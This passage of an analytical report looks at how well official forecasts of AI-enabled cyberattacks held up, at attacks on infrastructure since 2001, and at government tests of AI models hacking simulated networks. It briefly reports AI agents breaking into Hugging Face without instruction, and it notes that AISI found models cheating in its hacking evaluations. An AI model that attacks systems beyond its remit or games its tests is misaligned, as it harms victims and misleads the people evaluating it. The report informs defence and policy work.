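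| Judgment | Probability given | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve existing methods of attack more than it creates new ones (2025) | Highly likely, 80–90% | Right |
| The most significant development will be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws (2025) | Highly likely, 80–90% | Right |
| Cyber threats will become more frequent and intense (2025) | Almost certain, 95% or more | Unclear |
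| Attackers will develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 (2025) | Unlikely, 25–35% | Probably happened |
| Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 (2026) | Highly likely, 80–90% | Still open |

The analysts were right about the general direction. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still used known flaws, stolen passwords and trickery. Among large organizations, 88 percent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said publicly in November that AI had let attackers find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale but had not led to new ways to attack.

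Software flaws have become the main concern, as the analysts expected. At a 2026 event covered by The Record, the security minister Dan Jarvis cited tests in which Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws, some of which people and automated tools had missed for more than 20 years. By November, according to Martin, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month.

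It is harder to tell whether attacks have become more frequent and intense. Martin writes that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, down from 204 in its review for the previous year. Unless the NCSC changed how it rates incidents, serious attacks on Britain became much rarer while AI was improving very quickly. AI may still have made the threat worse than it would otherwise have been, but an analyst who had predicted the count from the capability of AI models would have wrongly expected a rise.

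### The judgment on fully automated attacks

In their 2025 judgment on automation, the analysts wrote that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop." They did not predict that such attacks would arrive or become likely in 2027, and they gave no date by which they expected them.

In the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed, AI did much of the intrusion but people directed it, so the case fits the judgment. The break-in at Hugging Face does not fit it, because nobody had instructed OpenAI's agents to attack and no skilled attacker was involved.

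On an ordinary reading, the event that the NCSC called unlikely happened more than a year after the forecast and before its end date. That reading can be disputed on the grounds that nobody intended an attack, or that this one was not "advanced." The NCSC did not define that word, and the same flaw made a fifth of the Canadian forecasts hard to score. A 30 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 if the event happens, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for a 50 percent forecast. One such result does not prove poor judgment, because events with a 30 percent chance should happen about three times in ten. The sentence about skilled attackers is the plainer mistake, because the analysts attached no probability to it.

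Neither British assessment considered that a break-in like this one could happen without an attacker. The NCSC forecast how much AI would help each type of attacker: states, criminal groups, hackers for hire and activists. OpenAI's agents belonged to none of these types, and their owner had no quarrel with the victim. This omission comes closer than anything else in the AI record to what the 9/11 Commission meant by a failure of imagination, because the break-in did not fit the analysts' categories.

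### The speed of progress

The forecasters' most consistent error has been to underestimate how quickly AI is advancing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the computer-security tasks that models can complete on their own. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

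Small changes in the estimated doubling time soon make a large difference. Task length grows almost threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and almost sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months. An agency that plans a two-year program on the slower estimate would prepare for tasks 8 times as long as today's, while the faster estimate implies tasks about 34 times as long. The institute tracks these figures partly so that governments can prepare, and it had to revise them within three months.

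In December 2026, a month after its annual review, the NCSC published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The phrase "step change" suggests that the NCSC had not expected so large an advance so soon. It had correctly warned readers to expect technical surprise, but that warning was no more useful for deciding what to do than the 2001 reports that something very big was about to happen.

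### American forecasts

American intelligence agencies publish an annual threat assessment for Congress, but outsiders can rarely check whether its forecasts were right. In 2024 the agencies judged that China would consider aggressive cyberattacks on American infrastructure if it believed a major conflict with the United States was imminent. Mandel and Barnes left out conditional forecasts like this one, and no such conflict has followed. In 2025 the agencies wrote that China's military probably planned to use large language models for deception, such as fake news and imitation personas, but they gave no date. Such statements help officials decide whom to worry about, but they are too hard to falsify to provide much evidence about how well the agencies foresee threats.

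The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, made a bolder forecast in a June 2026 alert about AI's effect on computer attack and defense: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Six months later, the capability clearly exists, but there has been no wave of successful attacks. In November, Horne still described an unprecedented rise in incidents as a real prospect for the coming months. Officials in 2001 were also right that an attack was coming, but the dates they predicted kept passing without one.

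### The new forecast for 2028

The NCSC's latest forecast is more specific than any warning Clarke gave about computer attacks, because it names a type of attack, a type of target, a year and a probability. It is also much more modest than some coverage suggests. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) left ransomware out of its headline and opening sentence, and a reader could easily picture a national blackout. The forecast would come true if AI-powered ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, took down a hospital trust's appointment system for a week.

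Scoring the NCSC's forecast will still take some care, because "AI-powered malware" could mean software that an AI wrote or software that consults an AI model while it runs. Criminals already use AI to write code, so under the first definition the forecast would be easy to fulfil. The NCSC could settle this by publishing a definition now, which would stop people in 2028 from choosing whichever meaning supports their verdict.

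It also predicted that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations by 2028. This is a fairly safe prediction, since it concerns known enemies doing more of what they already do. The Canadian analysts did well on similar questions. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will change attackers' speed and scale but not their goals.

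### Danzig's case for expecting to be wrong

Richard Danzig thinks governments should rely less on prediction. In *Driving in the Dark*, a 2011 paper for the think tank CNAS, he argued that defense planners will always need more foresight than anyone can supply. He wrote that planning for several scenarios is good practice but will not prevent failures of prediction, because the real event may not be among them. He recommended reducing the dependence on correct predictions by shortening the time between designing equipment and using it, delaying decisions that can wait, choosing adaptable equipment, building more of it to last only a short time, and supporting competing approaches.

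He applied this reasoning to AI in a 2025 paper for RAND, *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and National Security*, and explained it to ChinaTalk that July. He compared AI's arrival to the shift from feudalism to markets, whose effects on family life, cities and public health nobody in 1500 could have predicted. He expects changes of that size within perhaps a decade. His advice applies whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in the long run, because, he said, whoever moves first has a large advantage that soon disappears. A government that repairs its software before others attack it is much safer than one that makes the same repairs a year later.

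Danzig would therefore start by adding senior officials with deep expertise in AI, giving other officers a working knowledge of it, and building closer ties to the companies that develop it. An organization with these can react to developments it did not foresee. He also thinks the Defense Department neglects cyberspace because of its structure. The Army gives most weight to land, the Navy to the sea and the Air Force to the air, but no service has cyberspace as its main concern.

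Danzig's interviewers raised two mistakes that officials make in planning for AI. Some put off acting because they expect a much more powerful AI to change everything later. Danzig had met this attitude in the 1990s, when he wanted to vaccinate some troops against anthrax and members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat. Teddy Collins, a former White House official, had more often seen officials expect too little of AI. People at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would agree that it was a very big deal, then suggest that it might speed up one existing process by 30 percent within 18 months. The NCSC's 2024 assessment was more sophisticated, but it also dealt mainly with how much AI would improve methods of attack already in use.

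Danzig cannot avoid prediction entirely. His case for urgency relies on two forecasts, that AI will change quickly and that being early matters. The anthrax vaccine was also a bet on one germ, made when officials were, according to Lawson, already too preoccupied with exotic weapons. A government that refused to guess would have no way to choose between vaccines, cockpit doors and software repairs.

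Some defensive choices depend much less on guesswork than others. In the NCSC's latest review, state-backed hackers often got in through flaws that already had a patch, which the victim had been slow to install. An organization that installs patches promptly and checks who is using its accounts blocks many attacks, whether a teenager, a foreign army or a stray AI agent is behind them. This advice is easier to follow in an office than with operational technology, which often stays in service for decades. A water company, for example, may have to stop a pump to update the computer that controls it. In 2025 the NCSC singled out poorly secured operational technology as an area where faster exploitation of known flaws would increase the danger.

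## Cyberattacks on infrastructure since 2001

In a lecture at the Naval Postgraduate School in August 2010, Clarke said that an intruder inside a control system could wreck generators and pipelines by sending commands. He thought that "the difference between cyber espionage and cyber warfare is only a few keystrokes." Attackers have since stopped a major pipeline, cut off electricity and wrecked machinery. But as far as the public record shows, no cyberattack has killed a large number of people or left a region without power for more than several hours. One reason is that causing physical damage takes much more work than sending a few commands.

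### From a break-in to physical harm

An attacker who wants to do physical harm usually has to:

1. enter the organization's network;
2. reach the operational technology, which careful companies separate from their office computers;
3. understand the physical process well enough to know which change would be dangerous;
4. defeat the safety systems, which shut equipment down when a pressure, speed or temperature leaves its normal range;
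5. keep the staff from taking over by hand before the damage happens.

Attackers often break into networks, but understanding the physical process a network controls takes different knowledge. Someone who breaks into a waterworks' network may see a screen full of pumps and numbers without knowing which pump matters or how long the town could do without it. Two plants built for the same purpose can have different equipment, so what an attacker learns at one may be of little use at another. Some safety devices, such as mechanical relief valves, contain no computer to attack.

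Clarke was right that commands alone can wreck a machine. In 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator that way, but they knew the generator thoroughly and nobody was trying to stop them.

Attackers can sometimes skip stages. A criminal who just wants to interrupt a service may need access only to the office network. If a utility connects its control equipment directly to the internet, an attacker can reach that equipment without crossing another network first.

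Hackers often exaggerate how far they got, typically by publishing a picture of a control screen. *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape*, a mid-2026 assessment by the security firm SentinelOne, proposes checking, in order, whether the target is real, whether the hackers could see the screen, use it, and change a setting, whether the change affected the process, and whether that had a physical consequence. In June 2026, a pro-Iranian group called Handala claimed that it could have cut off the water supplied by the utility California Water Service. SentinelOne found evidence only of access to billing data and a positioning system that field crews used.

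### The main attacks

| Attack | Attributed to | Duration | Effect and known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, found in 2010 | US and Israel | Months | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges |
| Power cut, western Ukraine, December 2015 | Russian military | 1 to 6 hours | About 225,000 customers |
| Power cut, Kyiv, December 2016 | Russian military | About an hour | About a fifth of the city's demand at the time |
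| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Russian state research institute | Two emergency shutdowns | One petrochemical plant |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian military | Days to weeks | Over 60 countries; about $10 billion |
| Colonial Pipeline, US, May 2021 | Criminals | 5 days | About 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel; $4.4 million ransom, about half recovered |
| Energy sites, Poland, December 2025 | Russia | Short | One heating plant's turbine; no loss of heat to customers |
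| Water systems, US, July 2026 | Probably Iran | Varied | Over 100 systems; some boil-water notices |

Stuxnet is the clearest case of attackers completing every stage. The malicious program changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Its makers needed years of work and detailed knowledge of the plant. Even so, Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium.

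Before the 2015 power cut in Ukraine, Russian hackers spent at least six months inside the networks of three regional electricity companies. They then used the companies' controls to open circuit breakers. Workers restored power the same day by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but the control centers took months to repair. Many American utilities rely more on automation and might have needed longer to restore power.

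The 2016 attack used more advanced software but caused a shorter blackout. Joe Slowik of Dragos concluded in 2019 that the hackers had wanted to disable protective devices, so that engineers would damage their own equipment when they restored the power. That part of the attack failed because the hackers made mistakes.

Triton probably came closest to killing people. It targeted the safety system of a petrochemical plant, which is meant to stop the process before an explosion or a release of toxic gas. The intruders' tampering caused the safety controllers to shut the plant down twice, and the investigation of the second shutdown uncovered the malware. Nobody has established whether the intruders meant to cause a disaster or wanted to be able to cause one later.

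The two attacks that most disrupted daily life in the West did not tamper with physical equipment. NotPetya erased data on office computers and spread so far beyond Ukraine that it hit Russia's state oil company. At Colonial Pipeline, criminals locked office computers to demand money, and the company shut down the pipeline itself, fearing the infection would spread. Panic buying then emptied thousands of gas stations. The criminals posted a statement saying they wanted to make money and had not meant to cause problems for society.

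Cyberattacks on hospitals have probably led to the deaths of individual patients. In June 2024, criminals disabled the computer systems of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals in London. King's College Hospital said a year later that a patient had died during the disruption, and that a long wait for a test result was one of several contributing factors. Such deaths are hard to count because the patients are already ill, so there may be more than the public record shows.

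### Volt Typhoon

Chinese hackers have been inside American infrastructure for years without using their access to disrupt it. Microsoft revealed the operation it calls Volt Typhoon in May 2023. In February 2024, US agencies and their allies reported that the hackers had got into communications, energy, transport and water networks, including some in the Pacific territory of Guam, and had stayed in some networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that China wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

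The main evidence for this reading is the choice of targets. Paul Nakasone argued that a water system holds no secrets worth stealing. Guam, also a target, has bases that American forces would need in a war over Taiwan. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. China publicly denies responsibility.

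It is much less clear how much damage the hackers could do. The agencies described access to office networks from which the hackers could try to move into operational technology. The group stayed for more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, and Dragos found that it had taken information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid. An intruder would want that information to understand the physical process. But outsiders cannot tell whether China has a tested way to cause a long blackout or only has access to many networks.

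### Poland and the war with Iran

Russia's cyberattack on Poland on December 29, 2025, came during snow and freezing weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, compares the attack to arson because its only purpose was destruction. The attackers broke equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms, which cut the farms' communication with grid operators. The farms kept generating electricity, and the grid would have remained stable even if all of them had stopped.

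On the same day, the attackers tried to erase data at a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked the attempt. They had apparently been exploring the plant's network on and off since March.

The attackers got further at a smaller plant serving 50,000 people, where they shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Operators reacted quickly enough that nobody lost heating. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) first made this public in August 2026. First reports of a cyberattack can therefore omit one of its most serious parts for months, which is a reason for caution about any list of cases, including the table above.

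The 2026 war with Iran again tested officials' fears of cyberattacks on infrastructure. In March, *Iran-linked hackers take aim at U.S. and other targets* (Klepper, 2026) reported concern that American power stations and water plants could be swept into "a wave of digital chaos." The war lasted 39 days before the ceasefire of April 7, according to FDD's *The Islamic Republic of Iran Attacks U.S. and Allied Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The most disruptive known attack on an American company during the war hit Stryker, a medical equipment maker, on March 11 and interrupted its ordering, manufacturing and shipping worldwide. Fortune (2026) described many of the other attacks as splashy, with little effect on the war.

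The more worrying attacks involved programmable logic controllers, small computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint warning with six other agencies, says that hackers linked to Iran had been interfering with these devices since at least March, and in a few cases had disrupted operations and caused financial loss. A July update added that they had disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns. At one site they overrode the instructions that kept the equipment within safe limits. Like the makers of Triton, these hackers had begun to tamper with safety systems, although the agencies did not describe any target as dangerous as a petrochemical plant.

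Days after that update, somebody attacked water utilities across the United States and locked operators out of their controllers. Some utilities lost pressure or had flooding, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). CISA (2026), the civilian cyberdefense agency, reported boil-water notices. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that over 30 of the systems were in Minnesota. CISA later counted more than 100 utilities attacked nationwide in July, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*.

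CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, claimed responsibility for the attacks on the US water sector. The US government had not confirmed this when Nikita Shah analyzed the attacks in CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*. Shah considered Iran the likely culprit and argued that the attacks were opportunistic, because they used basic techniques against devices with default passwords or no passwords. She credited utilities that switched quickly to manual operation with preventing severe harm.

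Opportunistic attackers can become more capable, however. On December 4, Geller (2026) reported in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* that CyberAv3ngers had started a new campaign in the United States and Britain. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that the group had moved from defacing monitoring screens to sabotaging computers used for safety.

### Why no attack has killed many people

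Paul Nakasone attributes foreign governments' restraint partly to fear of retaliation. In Axios' *The Big One*, he says they know that the United States would respond and is "not going to respond necessarily only in cyberspace." Such fear is a plausible reason China has not used its access. In 2010, however, Clarke told an audience at the Naval Postgraduate School that deterrence is poorly suited to cyberspace because proving who is behind an attack is immensely difficult.

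Attribution has become less of an obstacle since then. Polish investigators blamed Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) for the attack on Poland's power grid within about a month, although The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security firms ESET and Dragos suspected a different group. That group also works for Russia, so the disagreement would matter little to a government deciding whether to retaliate. Britain and the European Union formally blamed the FSB in July, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026).

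Fear of retaliation explains much less once a war has started. Iranian hackers failed to cause a catastrophe while the United States and Israel were bombing Iran, and Russian hackers failed to cause one after Russia had invaded Ukraine. Iran may still have feared a heavier response, but technical difficulty explains more of these failures.

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer explained the difficulty in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), a study of five Russian operations against Ukraine. He argued that attackers want speed, intensity and control, but usually have to give up some of one to gain another. Attackers who hurry make mistakes and have less time to learn the system. A more damaging attack is harder to prepare in secret and more likely to have unintended effects. Stuxnet was intense and fairly well controlled, but it took years. NotPetya was intense, but its makers lost control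 of it. Iran's attacks on water utilities were quick but mostly shallow. Shah similarly says that wartime favors easy operations over tailored ones, which can take years to develop.

Governments can also achieve more with other methods than with cyberattacks. In November 2022, Ukraine's prime minister said that Russian missile strikes had disabled almost half the country's energy system, far more than Russian hackers had in eight years. Iran's main source of pressure in 2026 was its ability to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. The United States used cyberattacks to support its bombers. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as saying that cyber and space operations had disrupted Iranian communications and sensors.

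A spy who attacks also loses valuable access, as Frank Cilluffo told senators in 2001. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, told Axios that "the big one" would hit a few targets or one industry, because it makes no sense to use the best weapons on everything at once.

Terrorists have kept using bombs and guns, as the skeptics of 2001 and 2002 expected. Clarke, who had warned of terrorist hackers in 2002, said eight years later that he had seen no evidence of cyberterrorism by any terrorist organization. He suggested that such groups might depend too much on the internet themselves to attack it.

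Luck explains only part of how these attacks turned out. The Saudi plant shut down safely because its controllers worked as designed, and Ukrainian workers could close breakers by hand because their companies had kept that option. Luck mattered more in the American water attacks. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency said the damage depended on what each captured device controlled and whether the utility could run without it, and nothing suggests that the attackers chose the devices with that in mind.

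Deterrence therefore best explains why powerful states have held back in peacetime, while the difficulty and low returns of such attacks explain the wartime record. All three constraints could weaken. A government that expected to lose a war might care less about retaliation, and one that had spent years preparing its access could strike quickly with less loss of intensity.

### The dispute over cyberwar

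The political scientist Thomas Rid made the best-known case against Clarke's view in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012). He used the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz's definition of an act of war, which must be potentially violent, serve as a means to an end, and have a political purpose. Rid argued that no known computer attack met all three conditions. He classified what people called cyberwar as sabotage, spying or subversion, and argued that it could reduce violence by giving governments an alternative to bombing, as Stuxnet arguably did.

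John Stone replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2013) that acts of war need force but don't have to kill anyone, since an air force that destroys an empty factory is still fighting a war. Much of this dispute is about the word "war," but a country that lost its electricity for a month would be in serious trouble whether the cause counted as war or sabotage. Rid's observation about the record matters more here, and it has held up well, since none of the attacks in the table killed large numbers of people.

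In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), Sean Lawson questioned stories in which a computer attack leads to the collapse of a society, which he calls cyber-doom rhetoric. He compared them with what historians and sociologists knew about blackouts, natural disasters and the bombing of cities. People in real disasters seldom panic, and they usually help one another. In August 2003, for example, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power without any general breakdown of order. Lawson thought that officials who planned for collapse would neglect more likely problems and ways to make infrastructure easier to repair.

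His evidence is persuasive about panic but less reassuring about deaths. Researchers later estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City. Texas attributed 246 deaths to a winter storm in February 2021, when millions of homes lost power for days in freezing weather. Society did not collapse in either place. During a blackout, neighboring regions can also usually send help, and no hostile government is trying to prevent repairs.

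Officials who reject the skeptics' conclusion now rely mostly on the argument about pre-positioning, which means gaining access to networks in advance so that they can be disrupted later. Jen Easterly told a House committee in January 2024 that China could respond to a crisis over Taiwan by disrupting American pipelines, water, telecommunications and transport simultaneously. Rid and Lawson drew on past attacks, which would reveal little about a capability that China was saving for a war. Pre-positioning also answers part of Maschmeyer's argument, because a government can do the slow work of preparing an attack in peacetime.

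This is the strongest reply to the skeptics, but access does not guarantee that an attacker can do damage. Passwords change, companies replace equipment, and defenders find intruders, so old access may fail when an attacker wants to use it. An attack on hundreds of organizations at once would also be much harder to control. Iranian hackers had entered the networks of an American bank and an airport in early February 2026, before the war, but SentinelOne says the timing does not prove why they went in. It argues that the access was dangerous anyway, because hackers who broke in to spy can later be ordered to carry out a destructive attack.

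### The evidence from 25 years without a digital Pearl Harbor

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the absence of a digital Pearl Harbor can prove. If the chance of one had been the same in every year since 2001, and each year were independent, the probability of 25 years without one would be:

P(no attack in 25 years) = (1 − annual chance)²⁵

If the annual chance were 10 percent, the probability of a record like this one would be about 7 percent, so the record is fairly strong evidence against a danger that large. But the probability is about 28 percent for an annual chance of 5 percent, and about 60 percent for 2 percent. The record is not enough to determine which of those two rates is closer to the truth. The difference matters a great deal for policy, because an event with a 5 percent annual chance is slightly more likely than not to happen within 14 years.

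Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, told Axios that an attack on an unprecedented scale was "assured" and might take one year or five. If he meant that he was 95 percent sure of a crippling attack within five years, he was assuming a chance of about 45 percent a year. That rate is inconsistent with the past unless something has changed.

The calculation assumes a constant chance of attack, but that chance may have changed. An attack requires a person or government with both the ability and the wish to carry it out, and for most of the past 25 years the two rarely went together. A few governments had much of the ability but good reasons to hold back, while terrorists who wanted mass casualties lacked the skill. The quiet record is therefore good evidence about how those governments behave outside a major war between them, but poor evidence about what a terrorist group would do with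 abilities that none has had before.

Ransomware has allowed criminals without government backing to cause serious disruption, mainly to make money. Their attacks closed a pipeline and delayed blood tests, even though they did not want a disaster. If more people gain the ability to carry out such attacks, harm could therefore increase well before anyone with al-Qaeda's aims acquires it.

If AI makes it easier to break into networks, how much more dangerous terrorists become depends on what has been holding them back. If they have lacked only a way into the network, they would become much more dangerous. If they have lacked an engineer's understanding of the plant, easier break-ins would mostly lead to more stolen data, locked computers and pictures of control screens, unless AI could supply the engineering knowledge too.

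## What AI adds to an attacker's abilities

The argument's third premise, that AI-enabled attacks are now where al-Qaeda's plot was in 2001, depends partly on the factual claim that AI lets attackers do much more than they could before. AI might find software flaws faster, let less skilled people carry out attacks, let one group attack more targets at once, or attack with no human in charge. Warnings about AI often don't distinguish between these effects, although researchers have measured some much better than others.

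### Tests on simulated networks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and the institute's later reports describe the most detailed public tests. Some are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve hidden data. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of the expert-level challenges. No model could complete any at that level before April 2025.

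Other tests use a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model must link many steps, as a real intruder would. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology. Both networks are small, nobody defends them, and the model starts with access to them. Zero Energy, a later AISI range, has much stronger security.

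| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
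| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With ten runs each, the difference between 3 and 6 successes on The Last Ones could be luck. The December results are much clearer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with no planted way in, unlike the earlier ranges. The Zero Energy network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research and, despite its name, has no power plant.

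*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the testers gave the models only an objective. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

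AISI listed many reasons not to equate Zero Energy with a real company. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network ran automated security software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. The network also had no cloud services or real users. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

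The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these differences. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, long enough for an alert security team to notice something and cut the intruder off. The configuration mistake matters less, because real networks have many mistakes of their own. Some of the differences may have made the test harder than a real attack, since few companies have a network this carefully built.

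A success rate can also overstate a model's skill if the model exploits the test itself. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

The evidence for rapid improvement is stronger. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in the autumn of 2025, would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. By May 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks in the same set, each of which takes an expert eight hours or more. Six tasks are a small sample, and some of the expert times are estimates, but those estimates would have to be very wrong to account for a change from minutes to hours.

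### Faster discovery of flaws

Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, tests whether the models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the challenges Irregular calls easy, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any elite challenges.

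GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI. Still, the evidence is stronger for AI's ability to find flaws than for its other effects, because Irregular used real products and software makers have had to fix many flaws that AI found.

The best-known claim about this ability came from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who said at a hearing on June 11, 2026, that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and Cyber Command. Warner was arguing that companies should have to test their most advanced models before releasing them.

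As vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Warner was in a good position to hear such things, but the hearing did not test his claim. The Senate Banking Committee's official page for the hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, one from a technology trade group and three from research organizations. None of them spoke for either agency, and Rudd was not among them, so Warner was repeating what he had heard elsewhere.

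Later that month an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which appeared in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official confirmed that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems. The model identified certain flaws within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

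Only Warner claimed that Mythos broke into the systems, rather than just finding vulnerabilities in them. Neither man described what access the testers started with, which other tools they used, or whether anyone was defending the systems. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so the testers presumably started from inside.

The claim became less accurate as it spread. After The Economist quoted Warner, people on social media wrote that the NSA had confirmed a breach, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The Economist's reporter, Shashank Joshi, said he should have added caveats and that it would be a mistake to take Warner's words literally. The test is good evidence that AI can quickly find flaws in systems the government guards closely, but poor evidence that an outsider with Mythos could break into them.

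Other models can find flaws too. More than 100 security experts wrote to the Trump administration in June that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good."

### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI has also found flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

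Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). According to the news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard banks use online.

Both companies now plan to switch to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had originally planned. According to SecurityWeek, federal agencies have until the end of 2030 or 2031 to switch their most important systems.

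Attackers must know about a weakness before they can use it. Two companies have separately used AI models to find previously unknown weaknesses, so a third group with equally strong models could probably find one too, and might not disclose it.

The danger that broken cryptography poses to infrastructure depends on the equipment. Utilities use cryptography to secure remote connections and to check that software updates came from the manufacturer. Many older controllers use none and execute any properly formed command, so an intruder would gain nothing by breaking cryptography. If an algorithm built into newer devices were broken, replacing those devices could take years.

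### Less skill needed

The evidence that AI helps unskilled attackers is much weaker. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Its testers only had to tell the models what to achieve on Zero Energy, which suggests that a novice could do the same, but experts had already connected the models to the network, supplied their tools and disabled their safeguards.

The danger also depends on how soon anyone can get a capable model. People can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor or refuse their requests. In mid-2026, AISI found that the hacking skills of two leading open-weight models matched those of restricted models released 4 to 7 months earlier. That lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

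If the shorter delay applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, people will be able to download an equally capable model between March and June 2027. But the pattern may not hold. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat jumps as large as Mythos Preview's. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American models (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

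*How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) cites security experts who say that AI is dramatically lowering the barrier to attacking operational technology. The specialized knowledge these attacks required used to deter hackers. The experts' reasoning is plausible, but they offered opinions rather than measurements, and at least some of them work for companies that sell protection.

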